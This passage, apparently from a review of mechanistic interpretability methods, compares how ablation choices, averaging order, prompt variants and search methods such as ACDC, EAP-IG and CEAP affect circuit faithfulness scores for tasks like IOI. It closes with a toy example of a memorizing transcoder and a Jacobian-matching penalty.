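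They then compared seven papers from 2020 to 2023, including those by Wang and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues. The table lists them by what each studied. "Restore circuit" means putting clean values into the circuit on a corrupted prompt, and "ablate complement" means removing everything outside the circuit on a clean prompt.

| Subject of the paper | Granularity | Component | Replacement value | Positions | Test |
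|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | From clean prompt | All | Restore circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | From clean prompt | Specific | Restore circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Nodes (paths in the search) | Mean | Specific | Ablate complement |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edges | From corrupted prompt | All | Ablate complement |
| Docstring | Heads | Nodes | From clean prompt | All (specific in the search) | Restore circuit |
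| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Paths | From corrupted prompt | All | Ablate complement |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Paths | From corrupted prompt | Specific | Ablate complement |

No two papers made the same six choices. They also used different output measures, such as the logit difference, KL divergence and accuracy. A score of 87% in one paper and 95% in another therefore doesn't show that the second circuit is better.

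### Re-testing the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues got their 87% score by ablating nodes with mean values at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues repeated the test, changing one or more of these choices, and measured the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
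| Use values from corrupted prompts instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Consistently lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the mean | Higher with each increase |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than on prompts that name the recipient first |

The change from nodes to edges matters most for judging the circuit, because Wang and colleagues specified it as a set of edges. Ablating nodes leaves every connection between the circuit's heads open, including connections outside the circuit. The test that best matches their hypothesis therefore ablates edges and distinguishes token positions. On that test, the circuit's median score was well over 100%. This concerns Miller and colleagues, who think Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in the circuit,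 and might have included different edges, if they had seen scores above 100% or below 0%.

The docstring circuit, from a small attention-only model, was also sensitive to the method. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit did much better with mean values than with values from corrupted prompts. It did badly when they kept only the token positions that its discoverers had specified, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions.

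The third circuit shows most clearly how a replacement value can affect the answer. It comes from Pythia-2.8B, an open model, and the task is to identify whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues ablated the entire model with mean values, its accuracy was about 33%, which is chance level. With values from corrupted prompts, accuracy was 0%, because each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport and the replacement values carried that sport to the output. The circuit also scored 0% when tested with values from corrupted prompts. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, since they only wanted to locate where in the model the recall happens.

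### The order of averaging

Even when two researchers have identical measurements, they can get different scores by averaging them in a different order. Suppose they test a circuit on two prompts:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then divided. In this example, the ratio of means is 2.25 / 2.25 = 100%, a perfect score. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives a mean of ratios of 187.5%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores by dividing first on the real IOI prompts.

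The ratio of means weights each prompt's percentage by the model's logit difference on that prompt, so the first prompt counts eight times as much as the second: (4 × 75% + 0.5 × 300%) / 4.5 = 100%. The mean of ratios weights all prompts equally, so a single prompt where the model's logit difference is near zero can dominate the result.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) defend the ratio of means in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Search methods such as EAP-IG average each edge's score over all prompts, so they select for a circuit that accounts for the model's total behaviour, and the ratio of means measures that total. It is also less sensitive to prompts where the model's own preference is weak.

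A ratio of means can still hide errors, although these are good reasons to prefer it to the mean of ratios. In the example, the circuit's logit difference is 1 below the model's on one prompt and 1 above it on the other, so the errors cancel. Also reporting the average absolute error, which is 1 here, would reveal them.

### Scores on single prompts

Miller and colleagues found that errors on individual prompts can cancel out in the IOI circuit's average faithfulness score. With the ablation method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. A good circuit's scores should vary little, they argue, because otherwise researchers may have selected it partly for errors that balance out. They recommend reporting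 the worst case as well as the average.

Wu and colleagues reply that this variation is largely benign. A score becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.51, the share recovered is 15,100%, even though the two values differ by only 1.5.

To test this explanation, they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to fit several prompts at once. They measured unfaithfulness, |1 − f|, where f is the normalized ratio. The scores still varied widely. On one type of subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, most circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. Unfaithfulness tended to be high when the model's output barely changed between the corrupted and clean prompts. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, as one would expect if the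 division in f were responsible for the high scores. The same trends generally held for IOI and year comparison, and in a second model.

The gap doesn't shrink in proportion to the model's preference, and a small denominator doesn't explain why. Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute about as much as before. Suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 3.6 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, and the edges outside it contribute 0.4 on both. The circuit then omits 0.4 on each prompt, which is 10% of the total effect on the first and 50% on the second.

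This explanation is convincing for the extreme outliers but less so for the middle half of the IOI prompts, which excludes the outliers by definition. Researchers could check the worst case by looking at the largest absolute gap in logits, which avoids the problem of small denominators.

Adding edges to a circuit can also make its score on a single prompt much worse. For one prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but that adding more edges raised it to around 80. They suggest that the small circuit happened to match the model on that prompt while computing a quite different function elsewhere. A good score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a circuit computes the same function as the model.

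### A compiled model with two correct circuits

When two ablation methods disagree about a trained model's circuit, researchers can't check which is right, because nobody knows the true circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because researchers know the program, they can work out which edges it uses.

One program reads a string of characters and calculates, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled model uses one attention head, and an edge connects the input directly to it. The head uses this edge only to get the position of each token.

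Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. The edge carries positional information, which is the same in every string, so replacing its signal with the value from another string leaves that information intact. The model still works, and the edge appears unnecessary. Replacing the signal with zeros destroys the positional information, which makes the edge appear essential.

Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test ACDC and two other search algorithms. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but all three algorithms searched with replacement values from other prompts, or with estimates of those values' effects, and failed to recover the full circuit. Miller and colleagues instead defined it as the edges needed under resample ablation, and adapted the other two algorithms to work on edges, as ACDC already did. All three then perfectly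 recovered the circuits for this program and for one that reverses a sequence.

The algorithms had therefore been marked wrong for omitting an edge that their own test did not require. This can also happen when researchers judge an algorithm by its overlap with a circuit found by hand using a different ablation method.

### Is the ablation part of the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't by itself determine the best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. In the compiled model, the circuit from zero ablation is correct if the researcher counts keeping track of positions as part of calculating the proportion. Otherwise, the circuit from resample ablation is correct. They argue similarly that, for IOI, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, while mean ablation suits one who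 takes that decision as given and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

The argument is strong for information that stays constant across prompts, since one can say exactly what each method preserves. But some of the differences on IOI have nothing to do with the task. Calculating a mean from 100 prompts instead of 50 only gives a different estimate of the same average, and reversing the order of division and averaging doesn't change what happens inside the model. The choice between nodes and edges isn't entirely free either, since Miller and colleagues themselves say that researchers should test a set of edges by ablating edges, and a circuit with specified token positions by ablating at those positions. The score of well over 100% on the matching test is therefore evidence of a fault in the IOI circuit, and researchers can't dismiss it as the answer to a different question.

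Zhang and Nanda set out to recommend best practices. They compared random noise with values from other prompts, the logit difference with probability, and patching one layer with patching several. Miller and colleagues cite their warning that noise and zeros can push a model's activations far from their usual values, and consider mean and resample ablation more principled for this reason. This advice helps to rule out poor tests, but it doesn't settle whether to use mean or resample ablation, which gave different scores on all three circuits.

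Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. Comparing two circuits also requires using the same procedure for both.

### Prompts that repeat both names

Changing the prompts can expose problems that changing the ablation would not. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that should defeat it. Their ordinary prompts name John and Mary, then say that John gave a drink to someone, and the model must supply "Mary". The first variant adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. The second also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. A system that removed every repeated name would have no name left to give for either variant,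 and one that removed the most frequent name would answer "John" to the second.

Wang and colleagues had tested the full model, but not the circuit, on prompts like the first variant. Nainani and colleagues ran both the model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each type. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
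|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model became less certain as "Mary" occurred more often, while the circuit remained almost perfectly accurate. The circuit therefore performed well on a test designed to be impossible for it, even though it became a worse explanation of the model with each added sentence.

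Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation. The duplicate token heads detect repeated names, and the circuit includes them only at the second "John". With everything else ablated, the circuit can detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so the S-inhibition heads always steer the name movers away from "John". One of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the circuit.

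Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the usual label for the second occurrence of the subject's name. The researcher's choice of positions supplies the circuit with part of the answer. This effect doesn't show up on the ordinary prompts, because John is the only repeated name and the full model must also rule it out. The circuit could therefore score 0.895 on those prompts without detecting which name is repeated.

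Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. These circuits used all the original heads, with extra edges from the added tokens. Their edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, which is fair for the heads, since the model seems to reuse them. But the original circuit, with its original edges, does not explain the model's behaviour on the new prompts.

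### Circuits on variants of their own task

A larger study suggests that the IOI circuit is not unusual. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model has to output the contents of one box. Variants of a task differ in one respect at a time, such as the number of objects, the order of the names or the wording of the question.

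For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with the top 5% of edges from 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 others. They used GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but excluded tasks that a model did badly. To test whether the circuit for variant i also works on variant j, they calculated the shortfall

Δ = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j),

where f is the normalized ratio, C_i and C_j are the two circuits, and D_j is the test set for variant j. Both circuits face the same prompts, so this comparison doesn't penalize a circuit because a variant has a different baseline. Transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than they would expect from sampling noise, which they estimated by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test prompts. The typical allowance for noise was 5.6 percentage points.

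| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In one set of variants, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and each variant has questions about only one position in the list. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.80 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The eighth object's circuit scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 1.22 on questions about the first. Replacing the names in IOI with labels such as "Person X" caused failures in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for ordinary names scored 0.56 on the labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit.

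Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for variants of one task. When only one direction fails, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. They also warn that when the model itself is less accurate on a variant, a drop in score can reflect that variant's difficulty.

The totals need careful reading because the rule checks which score is higher, not which is closer to 1. When Rai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5's circuit for the eighth object on questions about the third, it scored 0.96, while the third object's own circuit scored 1.08. This counts as a failure to transfer, although 0.96 is closer to 1, and it is one of the two failures that put this pair among the seven. The circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, while the two-box circuit scored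 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, although the eight-box circuit's effect is almost twice the model's. A rule based on |1 − f| would classify both cases differently.

The threshold can also make small differences look like failures. Every addition circuit scored at least 0.90 on every variant tested, yet two of the five addition pairs count as transferring in only one direction. The noise allowance for addition was so small that a shortfall of a few percentage points could exceed it.

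### Negative scores

The normalized ratio is negative when a circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. This can happen because the search method found a poor circuit, so a negative score does not necessarily mean that the circuit opposes the behaviour. When circuits were scored on variants of their own task, the negative scores came from circuits found by EAP, the less accurate predecessor of EAP-IG. Many of these circuits were already poor on the kind of prompts used to find them. EAP's circuit for IOI with three people in GPT-2 small, for example, scored −0.85 on those prompts. Rai and colleagues say that comparisons between such circuits are not evidence about the model's mechanisms.

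EAP-IG's circuits all scored above 0.3 on their own variants, with a median of 0.90, and scored negatively only on other tasks. In GPT-2 small, the sequence completion circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and −0.47 on IOI. In Llama-3.1, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. These negative scores are more informative because each circuit could do the task it was found on.

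Rai and colleagues then mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit. In GPT-2 small, a circuit from a mixture of IOI and sequence completion scored 0.63 on both tasks. The separate IOI and sequence circuits, with the same number of edges, had scored 0.63 and 0.60 on their own tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 27% were in both separate circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit and 2% in neither.

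The poor transfer between the separate circuits is evidence that the model does the two tasks in different ways, although the two scores of 0.63 alone might suggest otherwise. The scores on two tasks were not always this close. When Rai and colleagues used EAP on a mixture of addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

One proposed remedy is to group the prompts before the search. The method calculates how important each edge is on each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns and finds a circuit for each group. It separated IOI from sequence completion without task labels. In the seven pairs where circuits failed to transfer in either direction, it mostly separated the two variants, and four pairs had circuits that clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative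 than random ones.

### Variance in the search

Before attributing a difference between two circuits to the prompts' wording, researchers need to know how much circuits vary when the wording stays the same. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as Hanna and colleagues had, but with edges instead of nodes. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58, while two random edge sets of the same size would have 0.026. Pairs of circuits from different variants had a median overlap of 0.45 if they transferred in neither direction, 0.55 if they transferred one way, and 0.54 if they transferred both ways. Most of the disagreement between variants' edges therefore also occurs within a single variant, and overlap hardly distinguishes pairs that transfer both ways from those that transfer only one way.

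Wu and colleagues traced part of this instability to the way EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a signal by the average slope, but the signal may move a lot in one step between the corrupted and clean prompts and little in another. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based EAP), weights the slope at each step by how far the signal moves in that step:

score = Σ slope_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k),

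where a_k is the signal's value after k of the K steps and the sum runs from k = 0 to K − 1.

Wu and colleagues give a three-step counterexample. Signal A moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1, so it changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies A's total movement, 1.67, by the average slope, 0.67, and gets 1.11. Signal B moves by 1 in each step with a constant slope of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1, and EAP-IG also gives it 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect. CEAP gives the correct values, 0.67 and 1. They prove that CEAP always ranks signals correctly when their effects add up, as in this example.

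Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on three tasks and four models. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and used each method to find a circuit from each sample. CEAP's four circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because ablating the excluded edges changes the signals in the rest of the model, so the scores no longer apply to the conditions in which the circuit runs.

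Circuits still differed between sentence templates under a better scoring method, CEAP. Wu and colleagues used it to find a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also found that circuits depended on the template for IOI and year comparison, and in Pythia-160M.

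A circuit found on one prompt can fail on another. Wu and colleagues tested this with one prompt that begins "The senators like to watch television shows and" and a second that begins "The teachers the parent". The score was the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.120, the prompt's own circuit scored 0.072, and the first prompt's circuit scored −0.224, meaning it favoured the wrong forms. The second prompt's circuit transferred much better, scoring 0.257 on the first prompt, where the full model scored 0.353. The overlap between the two circuits was only 0.126.

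They also tested whether sparse models, like those of Gao and colleagues, use one circuit for all templates. In the quotation-closing task, the average overlap between templates rose from 0.306 to 0.342 as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But overlap between different tasks also rose, so the increase may only mean that each connection serves more purposes when there are fewer of them. Two ordinary models had overlaps of 0.375 and 0.369, higher than that of any sparse model.

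Wu and colleagues infer from the differences between templates that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. Their results show that a circuit from one set of templates may fail on another. But this broader inference relies partly on low overlap between edges, and Rai and colleagues' results show that circuits can differ in nearly half their edges and still work on each other's prompts. Nainani and colleagues, who compared whole sets of prompts instead of single ones, found the same heads and most of the same edges in the circuits for all three kinds of IOI prompt. Researchers can test the inference more directly by running each circuit on templates not used to find it.

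## Why matching outputs may not show the same mechanism

Two circuits with different edges that both reproduce a model's outputs on the same prompts may be different mechanisms, or different partial descriptions of the same one. Matching outputs could show that the mechanism is the same only if the Model Assumption were true, meaning that identical predictions imply identical reasoning. Several researchers have therefore looked for competing explanations that all pass the usual tests.

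### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 circuits gave the correct answer on all the validation data.

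Méloux and colleagues then worked out what the neurons in each circuit might be computing. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.3 counts as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 0.7. The researchers accepted any interpretation of a neuron that was consistent with the interpretations of the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in total.

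They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its variables, as in causal abstraction. One of their two XOR algorithms computes OR and NAND (which is 0 only when both inputs are 1) and combines the results with AND. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then combines the results with OR. Both had perfect matches in the same network, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and the search found 159 such matches.

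When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. They skipped the densest circuits to save computation, so the true totals are higher. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as they had expected, but only up to four gates.

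These totals exaggerate the disagreement because circuits that differ by even a single connection count as separate. The two interpretations of the example neuron are also compatible, since its activation distinguishes three cases and each interpretation captures one of those distinctions. But the two XOR algorithms use different intermediate steps, and both passed a strict causal test.

Méloux and colleagues accept that a six-neuron network may be a poor guide to a language model, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

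### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. Several explanations can serve equally well if researchers only want to predict or control a model and say so. But the existing criteria are too weak for researchers who want to understand how the model works. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help much, because a completely different explanation might need only one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest combining several criteria and requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. They also accept that uniqueness may be impossible, as in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different entities but predict the same experimental results.

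Testing more interventions can remove some of the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which either of two redundant nodes, A and B, can carry an input X, which is 0 or 1, to the output. The circuits {A} and {B} are equally faithful and equally small, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help researchers choose between them. But if a researcher forces A to be 1, the model outputs 1 whatever X is, while the circuit {B} still outputs X. This difference rules out {B}, and forcing B to be 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}.

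This test, like Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, helps identify which parts of a network belong in the explanation. It is less useful for determining what those parts compute, because both XOR algorithms had already passed an intervention test.

### Two IOI circuits that share 4% of their edges

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but researchers can search for rivals on purpose. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, started with DiscoGP, the training method of Yu and colleagues, and found a circuit R for IOI in GPT-2. They then trained a second circuit with an extra penalty for reusing edges from the first:

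overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(l_e), for every edge e in R,

where E is the set of all edges and σ(l_e) is the probability that the new circuit keeps edge e.

Chen, Jin and colleagues tested two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in the two combined. Each circuit gave the right name on every test prompt when they set all edges outside it to zero. Twenty runs produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in all twenty. The results were similar for several grammatical tasks and for docstrings.

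Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model contains many competing mechanisms for a task, and that these are active in normal operation rather than serving as backups, but their results leave room for doubt. When they removed the first circuit, the model's accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept the model working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model contributes nothing.

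A much smaller circuit raises a similar doubt. Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen, Jin and colleagues found a chain of three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time by itself. It runs from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In the intact model, it works against the name movers. With everything else set to zero, it could put "Mary" ahead by lowering the score of "John", which occurs twice, by a larger amount. If that is what happens, the chain gives the right answer but is a misleading account of how the intact model reaches it.

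Removing any one of the chain's three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen, Jin and colleagues also found sparse, accurate circuits without any of the three edges when they searched separately on prompts with each order of the names.

A theorem about sums offers an explanation for why different circuits can produce matching outputs. If each edge adds a small amount to the answer, many different sets of edges will add up to nearly the same total. Suppose the right name needs a lead of more than 2 and six edges contribute 1 each. Any three edges are then enough, which gives 20 possible three-edge circuits, and the three edges left out of any one circuit form another. The theorem assumes that contributions add up at least approximately and that the answer has some margin for error.

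In this example, though, the intact model uses all six edges, so the two three-edge circuits are halves of one mechanism, and there is no point in arguing about which is the real one. Low overlap between accurate circuits is therefore good evidence that each is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the model has several ways of doing the task.

The output measure also affects how many circuits qualify. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two training objectives. When the objective only required the circuit to choose the right name, the lowest overlap between two runs on IOI was 0.064. When it required the circuit to match the model's whole output distribution, using KL divergence, the lowest overlap was 0.340. Choosing correctly between two names is an easy test, and some of the circuits that seem to be competing explanations would probably fail a stricter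 one.

### Different edges, same computation?

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one task, but concluded that they implement the same mechanism. In their task, the model continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and tested each band as a separate condition, along with a control that sampled from all four. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

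In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the gap was larger than sampling error could explain. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. A researcher who compared only the edges might infer that the model handles rare and common words differently.

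To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one condition. If the added edges did something special for rare words, they should help mainly on rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they came from and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Across all five models, the ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the edges common to all five had not recovered.

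Another experiment swapped internal signals between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped signal at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is limited evidence about the mechanism, because the swaps that worked best were in late layers, where the signal may already contain the token to be copied. If so, the swap would succeed however the model had found that token.

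These tests did detect a real difference in small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from earlier in the prompt or give an answer it memorized in training. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recalling memorized answers depended on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, and edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

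The two rules, however, give different answers to the same question. A circuit that contains only one of them will fail on the other's prompts, so the transfer test detects a difference in function. Two mechanisms that gave the same answers on every prompt could still pass the test, because it also compares outputs. The frequency-band results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that the extra edges are specialized, and the two-rule experiment strengthens them, but they are weaker evidence for a single mechanism.

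### Consistency and specificity

A circuit might also explain a task poorly because it changes from one example to the next, or because the same circuit would be found for any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures circuits' consistency across examples and their specificity to a task. It covers six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

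For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of the model's components. The task's circuit S then consists of every component selected in at least half of the examples. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit C_i that belongs to S:

reuse = the average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|.

If an example's circuit has 50 components and 44 of them are in S, its reuse is 88%. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit to zero and record the drop in accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop on a task when they remove its own circuit, minus the average drop on that task when they remove another task's circuit. If accuracy on addition drops 60 points without the addition circuit and an average of 58 points without another task's circuit, the gap is only 2 points.

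They did this for circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers and for circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They repeated it with relevance patching (RelP), which estimates importance differently.

| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
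| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent across examples but not specific to their task, since removing one does about as much damage to other tasks as to its own. Circuits of neurons are more specific, but hardly any neurons recur across examples. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

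Much of this overlap comes from whole MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP layers. An MLP layer probably does many jobs, so finding it in two circuits is weak evidence that the tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani also point out that models may generalize by reusing components, in which case the overlap reflects how the model works rather than a fault in the circuits.

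The search method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Anyone who used overlap to decide whether two mechanisms are the same would conclude that the mechanisms EAP-IG found for addition and science questions are more alike than the mechanisms the two methods found for addition. Testing whether a circuit is necessary would not reveal this problem, because most of the circuits at both levels passed that test.

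### A transcoder that memorizes

The circuits discussed so far consist of the model's own parts. Some researchers instead replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Only a few of a transcoder's features are active on any input, which makes them easier to trace than neurons. But the transcoder is a new network, and it may compute the right output in a different way than the original layer does.

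Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this concern mechanistic faithfulness. A sparse autoencoder describes what a signal contains, whereas a transcoder describes how a layer computes its output, so a transcoder can also misdescribe the computation. Olah notes that this error is limited because each transcoder has to match the true signal after a single step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. His example shows that a transcoder can still misdescribe the computation within a single step, though he published it in August as an informal note with "low confidence throughout".

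The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Most inputs are random, with many zeros. A transcoder trained on them learns almost exactly the right features, one for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p:

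y = p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b),

where p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in x, and λ and b are learned constants. The original layer has no such feature and treats p like any other input.

The transcoder learns the memorized solution because training rewards sparsity. The correct solution needs three active features to handle the recurring input p, but the memorized one needs only one. Using fewer features is worthwhile only if p occurs often enough. Olah found that memorization depended on the product of p's frequency and how strongly training favours sparsity.

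With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorized feature's output on p is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1 in each of the first three places. This matches the original layer exactly, so comparing outputs on p cannot distinguish the two. If the first number is lowered to 0.5, the original layer returns (0.5, 1, 1), while the memorized feature returns ReLU(2.5 − 2) = 0.5 in all three places.

### Matching the slopes

The difference does show up in the slopes. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the original's table for the first three numbers has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorized feature's table has 1s everywhere. Olah therefore adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

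‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Here it is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal.

A real layer has hundreds or thousands of inputs and outputs, so computing the full tables would take a lot of computation. Olah instead multiplies both tables by v, a random list of numbers, and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the example, if each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, the squared difference is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, so the average is again 6.

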